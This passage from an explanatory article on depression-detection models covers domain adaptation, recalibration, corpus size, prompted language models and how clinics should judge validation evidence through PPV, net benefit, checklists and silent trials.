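where C_S is the matrix for the training corpus, C_T is the matrix for the new recordings, and the bars mean the sum of the squared differences between their entries. The adversarial objective can do a similar job if the clinic's recordings are one of the domains. Neither method needs diagnoses from the clinic.

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A cross-linguistic depression detection method based on speech data*, used covariance alignment to transfer a model from DAIC-WOZ to MODMA. They report an accuracy of 88.7% in English and 81.1% in Chinese, on average 21.9% better than models trained only on English. They also reduced the audio to 1,000 samples per second, which discards everything above 500 Hz, including many of the differences between microphones.

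These results are hard to trust because, according to Pattanayak and colleagues, Qin's team split the data by sample rather than by speaker, so the same person could be in both the training and test sets. Leakage could inflate the English score because the model was trained on English labels. The risk for the Chinese score depends on whether the method also used MODMA's labels, which Qin and colleagues don't specify in their summary of the method. If it did, the model could match a test speaker's voice to a label from the training data, and Pattanayak's experiment shows how much that can raise scores on MODMA. If it used only unlabelled Chinese speech, the overlap would matter much less because the model would have had no Chinese labels to learn from.

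Alignment can also do harm when the share of ill people differs between datasets. Suppose 31% of people in the training corpus are depressed, compared with 55% at the clinic. If alignment gives the features the same distribution in both, the model will flag the same share of people in both. A model that classifies everyone in the training corpus correctly will therefore flag 31% of people at the clinic and miss at least 24 depressed people in every 100 seen there.

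If prevalence is the only thing that has changed, a team can estimate it without labels. The share of patients the model flags is

q = π × sensitivity + (1 − π)(1 − specificity)

where π is the share who are ill. Take the sensitivity of 0.67 and specificity of 0.73 from the language model's results on E-DAIC. If the model flags 31% of a clinic's patients, π is (0.31 − 0.27)/0.40 = 0.10. The team can then lower everyone's probability to match. If 31% of the training corpus was ill, a probability of 0.50 becomes about 0.20. The estimate is rough, however. Even with 500 patients, π could be anywhere from about 0 to 20%, and it will be wrong if a new microphone has changed the sensitivity or specificity.

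### A new threshold and recalibration

When some local diagnoses are available, the simplest repair is to set a new threshold. The CMDC text model that Ishikawa and Duke tested on MODMA seems to have put everyone in the same class, but its AUROC was 0.672. If the scores of ill and healthy people follow bell curves of equal width, the best possible threshold would raise the model's balanced accuracy from 0.50 to about 0.62.

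Recalibration corrects the probabilities themselves. The team fits two numbers, an intercept a and a slope b, in

logit(p′) = a + b × logit(p)

where p is the old probability, p′ is the new one and logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). The intercept moves everyone up or down. A slope below 1 pulls extreme predictions towards the middle, which overfitted models often need.

Suppose a clinic diagnoses 200 patients, and the model gives half of them a probability of 0.80 and the other half 0.20.

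| Model's probability | Patients | Ill | After changing the intercept only | After changing intercept and slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 100 | 50 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 100 | 10 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

The model expected 100 ill patients and there were 60. Since logit(0.80) is 1.386 and logit(0.20) is −1.386, the full recalibration has to satisfy

a + 1.386b = logit(0.50) = 0
a − 1.386b = logit(0.10) = −2.197

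which gives a = −1.10 and b = 0.79. A later patient with a probability of 0.60 would get 0.31 instead.

Changing only the intercept (to −1.25, with b fixed at 1) corrects the total but leaves each group off by three points. With 200 patients, the 95% interval for the slope is about 0.52 to 1.07, which includes 1. The clinic therefore can't be sure that the slope needs changing, and the simpler correction might be the better choice. Neither correction changes how the patients are ranked, so AUROC stays the same.

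### Fine-tuning and personal models

If the ranking is poor, the team has to change the model's weights. It can fine-tune the model by continuing the training on local patients, or use a similar method that mixes those patients into the original training data. Pattanayak's team used the second method, adding 31 labelled Mandarin speakers to its English data. Its CLeaD method moves the features of people with the same label closer together, whichever language they speak. The paper describes CLeaD as working without fine-tuning on the target language, but it does need Mandarin labels.

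Logistic regression trained only on English speakers identified none of the five depressed Mandarin speakers in the test. When Mandarin speakers were added to the training data, it identified three and classified all five healthy speakers correctly. But training on the Mandarin speakers alone gave an F1 of 0.463 on individual segments, against 0.467 with mixed training. The improvement therefore seems to have come almost entirely from the Mandarin labels, though ten test speakers are too few to be sure.

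A model can also be fine-tuned to each person. Xu and colleagues suggest that an app could collect data for a few weeks, ask the user to complete some extra questionnaires, and adjust its model to that person. This makes sense for detecting relapse, provided the model predicts the person's next score better than assuming it will equal the last one.

A personal baseline is a less demanding version that needs only a few weeks of unlabelled data. Suppose someone's median is 8,000 steps a day, with a usual range of 4,000 to 12,000. A day of 5,000 steps becomes (5,000 − 8,000)/8,000 = −0.375, while the same day is normal for someone whose median is 5,000. But a person who has been depressed for the whole period will also look normal by their own standard, so personal baselines are better suited to detecting change than to detecting an illness that was already present.

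### More training data

Larger datasets might make some of these repairs unnecessary. Rutowski, Harati and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Toward Corpus Size Requirements for Training and Evaluating Depression Risk Models*, using data from their company, Ellipsis Health. Americans had answered personal questions aloud in an app and then filled in the PHQ-8. The training set had 51,543 responses from 6,579 people. The matched test set had 7,072 responses from 1,499 other people, with an average age of 32. The mismatched test set had 7,018 responses from 264 residents of a Californian retirement community, with an average age of 64.

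The team combined five training sizes, from 200 to about 51,000 responses, with six test sizes, from 200 to about 7,000. For each combination, it trained and tested a text model and an audio model on 25 random draws. Models trained on 200 or 500 responses had low and highly variable AUROCs. The text model improved clearly with 2,000 training responses, the audio model only with 20,000. Test sets with fewer than 1,000 responses gave noisy results even when the training set was large.

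More training data also improved scores on the retirement community, but they stayed lower than on the matched test. Differences other than age may explain the gap. The older people used different devices, and their answers averaged 76 words, compared with roughly 180 in the main dataset, so the models had less input. Each older participant also contributed about 27 responses, so the number of responses overstates the amount of evidence.

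These results suggest that many published models were trained on too little data, since most corpora have at most a few hundred people. As a rough guide, fine-tuning a text model trained only on general language may take thousands of responses, although one already trained on another depression corpus might need fewer.

Larger pretrained models don't reliably close the gap either. Pattanayak's larger speech model improved the English results but didn't consistently improve the Mandarin ones.

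### Language models without clinical training

General language models might transfer better because they aren't trained on a single clinical dataset whose shortcuts they could learn. The best evidence is Ishikawa and Duke's test of gpt-oss-120b on E-DAIC, where it reached an AUROC of 0.825, well above the 0.647 of a text model trained on that dataset. They prompted the model to score each PHQ-8 question before giving an overall probability. A team at a clinic that uses the Hamilton scale could change the prompt to use Hamilton items instead, whereas an ordinary classifier would need retraining.

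Ishikawa and Duke still needed other participants' labels to set the model's cutoff, which was about 0.15. A clinic that used a cutoff of 0.5 would probably have missed many depressed people. The researchers also can't rule out that the model's original training data included E-DAIC, although restricted access to the corpus makes this unlikely.

Trained models can still outperform prompted language models on data from the corpus they were trained on. *Explainable Multimodal Depression Recognition in Clinical Interviews via PHQ-Aligned Symptom Summarization* reports a macro-F1 of 0.763 for GPT-5.5 given four examples on the DAIC-WOZ development set, against 0.939 for the best trained model. But the trained model had learned from other interviews in the same corpus and could use the shortcuts they contain, and researchers often choose their best model using the development set. The comparison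 therefore doesn't show which would do better in another clinic. A 2025 review, *AI Models for Depressive Disorder Detection and Diagnosis*, found conflicting evidence on whether language models generalise better with or without fine-tuning, and suggests that this depends on the amount of data and how much the datasets differ.

Few tests use truly independent corpora. *Dep-LLM* (2026) compares 21 open language models on DAIC-WOZ and uses E-DAIC to check that the results generalise. It describes E-DAIC as having only automated interviews, but the two corpora share sessions, so many participants were in both tests unless the researchers removed the overlap.

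*Leveraging Large Language Models for Cost-Effective, Multilingual Depression Detection and Severity Assessment* (2025) has a better design because it compared models on DAIC-WOZ and the Chinese corpus CMDC, chose the best, and only then tested it on a third dataset. It also tried giving the model examples from a different dataset, as a clinic without its own labelled interviews would have to do. *OAK-Mind* (2026) takes a similar approach with phone data, using a group of language-model agents, without training them, to infer changes in mental health.

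### When labels are the only remedy

No method that works without labels is reliable under concept shift. Two clinics' recordings can have the same distribution even though the same behaviour goes with different diagnoses. A method that uses only the recordings will produce the same model for both clinics, and that model can't be right for both.

By the earlier counts, 15 of the 62 patients in PDCH are depressed at a Hamilton cutoff of 17 but not at 24. Any prediction that a method adapting without labels makes for one of these patients will be wrong under one of the two cutoffs. Telling a language model which cutoff applies could help, but only because the cutoff is information about the labels.

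Differences in behaviour, such as how often healthy people smile, are harder to handle because nobody can look them up. Aligning the datasets may match the smile counts but still link them to the wrong diagnosis, and the team has to diagnose some local patients to check. With 30 ill and 30 healthy patients, a model that guesses at random would have an AUROC between about 0.35 and 0.65 in 95% of tests. A sample of this size can therefore distinguish a model that still ranks patients well, with an AUROC of 0.80, from random guessing, but it is too small to do the same for a model that has fallen to 0.60.

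## Deciding whether the evidence justifies clinical use

A clinic considering a depression model usually sees its accuracy first. An accuracy of 80% might come from a test at another hospital, or from the best of 20 models tested on one small dataset.

### A pooled accuracy of 0.80

Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, reviewed 123 papers on detecting depression from spoken or written language. Of the 129 results in those papers, 73 used DAIC-WOZ, E-DAIC or related data. The team pooled only one result per dataset, so it didn't count the same interviews 73 times. Average accuracy across 43 studies was 0.80, with a 95% interval of 0.76 to 0.83. (These figures come from the preprint of November 2025. The journal *npj Digital Medicine* published the review in 2026.)

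Fisher's team included only studies that tested their models on an "external sample", but counted cross-validation as an external test. Most entries in its table of non-DAIC datasets are cross-validations or splits of a single dataset. In one, each of 94 therapy clients supplied three texts for training and one for testing, so everyone in the test set was also in the training set. One clear exception is a model trained on E-DAIC and tested on 20 university students. It was right 65% of the time, though it had to predict a level of severity, which is harder than a yes-or-no classification.

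The team also exempted language models that classify text directly, on the grounds that nobody fits them to the data. But two of the entries with no validation listed, with accuracies of 0.91 and 0.90, are versions of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on labelled examples.

The pooled figure therefore mostly describes internal validation. It also averages only the best model from each study. Maran, Braquehais and colleagues (2025) give an idea of how much that choice matters in *Performance of Automatic Speech Analysis in Detecting Depression*. When they pooled 105 speech studies, accuracy was 0.81 using each study's best result and 0.66 using its worst. The worst results aren't a fair summary either, since researchers often include weak models for comparison.

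Fisher and colleagues found no evidence of publication bias, but their tests can only detect missing studies, not a problem that all the studies share, such as reporting only the best of several models. They also found no significant relation between sample size and accuracy, whereas in the autism studies described earlier, smaller studies tended to report higher scores.

The narrow interval around 0.80 applies to the average and not to any particular model. The studies varied enormously, with a between-study variance of 0.471 on the log-odds scale. An accuracy of 0.80 has log-odds of 1.386, so about 95% of similar studies should fall within

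1.386 ± 1.96 × √0.471

which runs from 0.04 to 2.73, or from 51% to 94% accuracy. A new study could land almost anywhere between a coin toss and near-perfection, even with the same lenient kind of validation.

Accuracy also depends on how many people in the test were ill. One study in Fisher's table, by de Hond and others, looked for depression in emails that cancer patients had sent to their care teams. The model's accuracy was 92.5%, among the highest in the table. But only 127 of the 4,070 patients were depressed, so labelling everyone as not depressed would have been 96.9% accurate. The model found 13% of the depressed patients and had an AUROC of 0.54. The table also lists 0.925 as its precision, the share of flagged people who are ill. That must be wrong, because a sensitivity of 0.13 and an F1 of 0.091 imply a precision of about 0.07.

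Balanced accuracy could be calculated for 16 studies in the review, and it averaged 0.71. These aren't the same set as the 43 studies used for the 0.80 accuracy figure, so the gap between the two figures is only a rough guide to how much unequal group sizes inflate accuracy.

### How often researchers test elsewhere

Other recent reviews also find that external tests are rare, although they define them differently. *Smart Devices and Multimodal Systems for Mental Health Monitoring*, a 2026 review, found that 3 of 44 models had been tested on independent data and that none had been tested prospectively, on new patients enrolled after the model was finished. It puts the usual drop in performance in new populations at 15 to 30 percentage points, which seems to be a general estimate rather than an average from the three tested models.

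Arias de la Torre, Dahl and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, covered ten studies of depression screening. They write that eight of the studies tested their models only on data from the same source as the training data, but they mark four as externally validated in their table. Of those four, one used only E-DAIC and another used DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC, which share sessions.

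In psychosis research, Mok and colleagues found four studies that externally tested models of social and occupational functioning, and accuracy fell in all four. In *Artificial intelligence in mental health care*, Abu-Mahfouz, AlFehaid and colleagues (2026) surveyed 31 reviews and found typical AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.88 in internal validation. External results were scarce and usually lower.

In intensive care, a neighbouring field, the 2025 review *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* found that a third of studies had an external test, in which AUROC often fell by only 0.05 to 0.1. Those models use laboratory results and other hospital data, which vary less between sites than recorded interviews do. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (2026) lists two voice models with AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.89 in internal tests. On other datasets, the first fell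 to 0.78 and the second to between 0.77 and 0.82. Despite its much higher internal score, the first model did no better than the second on other datasets, so a very high internal score may be a poor reason to choose a model.

### What a score means for patients

Suppose a model has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80 and keeps both in a new clinic. If π is the share of all patients who are ill, the model's positive predictive value (PPV) is

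PPV = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity)(1 − π))

Here are the results for 1,000 patients:

| Share ill | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 100 | 80% |
| 20% | 160 | 160 | 40 | 50% |
| 10% | 80 | 180 | 20 | 31% |
| 5% | 40 | 190 | 10 | 17% |

So four in five flags are correct when half the patients are ill, but only about three in ten when a tenth are. Research samples are much closer to the first row. In the speech studies that Maran and colleagues reviewed, an average of 45.9% of participants were depressed, compared with an estimated 3.8% of the world's population. With the pooled best sensitivity of 0.84 and specificity of 0.83, PPV would be 81% in the average study and 16% in the general population.

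A low PPV may be acceptable if a flag leads only to a short conversation. One way to judge this is by net benefit, which is the number of cases found minus a weighted number of false alarms. Suppose clinicians at a clinic with 10% prevalence would accept up to four unnecessary interviews to find one depressed patient. Each false alarm then counts as a quarter of a case. For every 1,000 patients, the model finds 80 cases and raises 180 false alarms, so its net benefit is 80 − 180/4 = 35. Interviewing nobody scores 0, and interviewing everyone scores 100 − 900/4 = −125, so the model seems worth using.

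But most clinics could use the PHQ-9 instead. Negeri and colleagues found that it had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.85 against semi-structured interviews, which would give it a score of 85 − 135/4 ≈ 51.

Arias de la Torre and colleagues conclude that language models perform about as well as the PHQ-9. This comparison favours the models, because nine of the ten studies used the PHQ-8 or PHQ-9 to label people, so the models' errors are added to the questionnaire's. Suppose the PHQ-9 has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.85 against a diagnosis, and a model agrees with it for 80% of people who screen positive and 80% of those who screen negative. If the model's errors are unrelated to the questionnaire's, its own sensitivity and specificity against a diagnosis are each 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.71. Among 1,000 people, 100 of them with depression, the model would produce 71 true positives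 and 261 false positives. Its net benefit would be about 71 − 261/4 = 6, hardly better than interviewing nobody.

A speech model could still be worth having if it reached people who never fill in a form, but a study would have to show that by counting the extra cases the clinic finds.

### Standards for judging a validation

Two checklists cover most of what a reader should check. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, lists what a paper on a prediction model should report. For validation, this includes how the researchers divided their data and how the test data differ from the training data in setting, eligibility criteria, predictors and outcome. It also includes the reasoning behind the sample size, and performance with confidence intervals, including in important subgroups.

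PROBAST+AI is a tool for judging whether a study's result is likely to be biased and whether it applies to the reader's patients. Arias de la Torre and colleagues describe it as having 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. The reader then rates the concern as low, high or unclear.

Good reporting makes errors easier to find but doesn't prevent them. Arias de la Torre's team gave most studies a low risk of bias for predictors because they described the model's architecture and features in detail. But researchers can describe a model fully and still train it on the interviewer's follow-up questions. Danylenko and Unold found that at least 28 of 66 papers on DAIC-WOZ used the interviewer's words as input. They also found that only five of the 66 met their minimum standard for reproducibility, and ten had public code.

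Zhang and colleagues scored studies against the older version of the TRIPOD reporting guideline and found that better-reported models also performed better. With only 15 models, this association could have many explanations. The team also excluded papers published before 2024 that averaged fewer than one citation a year, which may have removed careful studies with unexciting results.

Simple quality criteria can penalise a realistic test. Fisher's team marked studies down if one group was less than a tenth the size of another. The cancer email study fails that criterion because it had 31 patients without depression for every patient with it, but many clinics would have a similar imbalance.

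Neither checklist can make up for a small test. The next table shows the 95% intervals for a model whose sensitivity and AUROC are both 0.80.

| Ill / healthy people tested | Sensitivity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 30 / 30 | 0.63–0.90 | 0.69–0.91 |
| 100 / 100 | 0.71–0.87 | 0.74–0.86 |
| 100 / 900 | 0.71–0.87 | 0.75–0.85 |
| 250 / 250 | 0.75–0.84 | 0.76–0.84 |

Testing a model on 30 people with depression and 30 without can leave it unclear whether the model misses one depressed person in ten or more than one in three. The usual minimum of 100 in each group is enough to rule out a useless model, but probably not to choose between two decent ones. When a sample has fewer ill people than healthy ones, adding more healthy people helps little. At 10% prevalence, a clinic needs about 1,000 consecutive patients to get 100 who are ill.

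### Trying the model on local patients

Even a large external test usually relies on previously collected data. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, a 2025 meta-analysis, points out that such results show how stable a model's performance is across datasets, not whether the model is usable in practice. It suggests that the true test of a clinical model may be a prospective one.

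The safest way to start is a silent trial. The clinic runs the frozen model on new patients but hides the results from the clinicians treating them, so a bad prediction can't affect care. The team should write down in advance what result would justify going further. It should also count the patients for whom the model gives no answer, for instance because a recording failed. If those patients tend to be the most withdrawn, leaving them out makes the model look better than it is.

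Some patients also need a diagnostic interview. If the clinic interviews only people the model flags, it never finds the cases the model missed, and the model's sensitivity appears to be 100%. Interviewing everyone is expensive, so a compromise is to interview everyone flagged and a random sample of the rest.

In the 10% row of the earlier table, the model flags 260 of the 1,000 patients and leaves 740, of whom 20 are depressed. If the clinic interviews a random quarter of the 740, it should find about five missed cases, which it multiplies by four to estimate the total of 20. But a count of five is compatible with a range of about 2 to 12, so the true number missed could be between 6 and 47. The estimated sensitivity is 0.80, with a range of about 0.63 to 0.93. The clinic has avoided 555 interviews, but its estimate is about as imprecise as one from a test with 30 ill people.

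Estimates for subgroups have the same problem. If 30 of the 100 depressed patients are men and the measured sensitivity among them is 0.80, the true sensitivity could be 0.63. Researchers seldom report results by subgroup. Of the ten studies that Arias de la Torre's team reviewed, only one compared the sexes, and it found AUROCs of 0.87 for men and 0.86 for women. A clinic can't expect to detect small differences between groups, but it can check whether the model fails badly in any group, and it can pool its results with other clinics' to detect smaller differences.

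If the model still ranks patients well but its probabilities are off, the team can recalibrate it on some of these patients and test it on others. The next step is a limited trial in which clinicians see the model's results. The trial should measure what changes for patients, such as how many people start treatment who would otherwise have gone unnoticed, because clinicians may ignore a correct flag or trust a wrong one.

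The clinic has to keep monitoring the model after that. The share of people flagged is the easiest thing to track, since it needs no diagnoses. The model in this example should flag 26%. With 200 patients a month, chance alone would move that share by about six points either way, so a month with 40% would need an explanation. There may be more ill patients, or someone may have changed the microphone. The clinic can tell which only through new interviews, so it should keep interviewing a small random sample of patients. If the model runs on a vendor's language model, any update by the vendor leaves the clinic using a different model from the one it tested.

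The clinic also needs a plan for someone in crisis, including who reads the result and how quickly. Abu-Mahfouz and colleagues found that reviews often discuss privacy and bias but cover accountability, monitoring and crisis procedures inconsistently.

### Whether a model has to work everywhere

Some researchers argue that external validation is the wrong goal. A hospital in Madrid needs a model that works on its own patients this year, even if the model wouldn't work in Tokyo. A good result at another hospital can't guarantee that it will work in Madrid. A model might also do better by using local patterns that are real but don't hold elsewhere, such as how students at one university spend a weekday. On this view, each site should test the model itself and repeat the test regularly.

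No number of external tests can replace a local one, because prevalence, thresholds and the consequences of a flag all differ between clinics. But few clinics can recruit 100 depressed patients for a test, let alone do it every year. External tests let them discard weak models before testing locally. A clinic that knew how Ishikawa and Duke's two near-perfect pipelines had performed on other corpora probably wouldn't spend a year interviewing patients to test either one.

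A model can also pass a local test for the wrong reasons. For example, if it relies on the interviewer's follow-up questions, it will do well until the clinic introduces a fixed script. Failure on a second site's data could reveal this before anyone depends on the model. External tests are therefore most useful for choosing a model and finding its weaknesses, while local tests are most useful for deciding whether to use it in the clinic.

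In their 2021 principles for good machine learning practice, the American, Canadian and British device regulators called for test data independent of the training data, testing under clinically relevant conditions, and monitoring after release. Under the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, data for high-risk systems should reflect the setting in which people will use them. Neither document requires each hospital to run its own validation, so a clinic shouldn't take a product's approval as evidence that it works on local patients.

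There is still little published evidence on tools in ordinary care. Karlin, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System*, tested a speech and language model in an organisation that both insures and treats patients. This is a more realistic setting than a research interview, but the study was retrospective, so it can't show whether patients do better when clinicians see the scores.

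### A checklist applied to a chatbot

One of the more promising entries in Fisher's table is a Romanian study by Podina and others of the chatbot aiCARE, which interviews people in writing. The model came from an earlier study of the same chatbot. Arias de la Torre's team lists what appears to be the same study, but the two reviews differ on its size, language, type of model and whether the test was external. One gives an F1 of 0.85 and the other an AUROC of 0.85. A clinic would need to check Podina's paper before relying on either review.

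| Question | What the reviews indicate |
|---|---|
| Did the test use new people from another setting? | New people, by Fisher's account, but the same chatbot |
| Were there enough ill and healthy people? | Yes, 397 and 367 |
| Does it beat a constant answer? | Yes, 84% accuracy against 52% |
| Is the input separate from the label? | Hardly: the earlier study sorted written answers into the PHQ-9's response options, and the PHQ-9 supplied the label |
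| Do the participants resemble the clinic's patients? | Only at a similar student service: they referred themselves at a university and averaged 21 years old |
| What is the PPV at the clinic's prevalence? | About 32% at 10%, if sensitivity stays at 0.93 and specificity at 0.78 |
| Are the probabilities calibrated? | No calibration curve, by Arias de la Torre's account |
| Does it improve on current practice? | Unknown, since people could fill in the PHQ-9 directly |

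This evidence would justify a silent trial at another Romanian student service, with the chatbot's predictions checked against diagnostic interviews. It wouldn't justify using the chatbot in primary care, where patients are older and fewer are depressed. Even at a university, the chatbot can't predict PHQ-9 scores better than the PHQ-9 does, so the trial should also measure how many students who would have left the questionnaire blank finish the chat.
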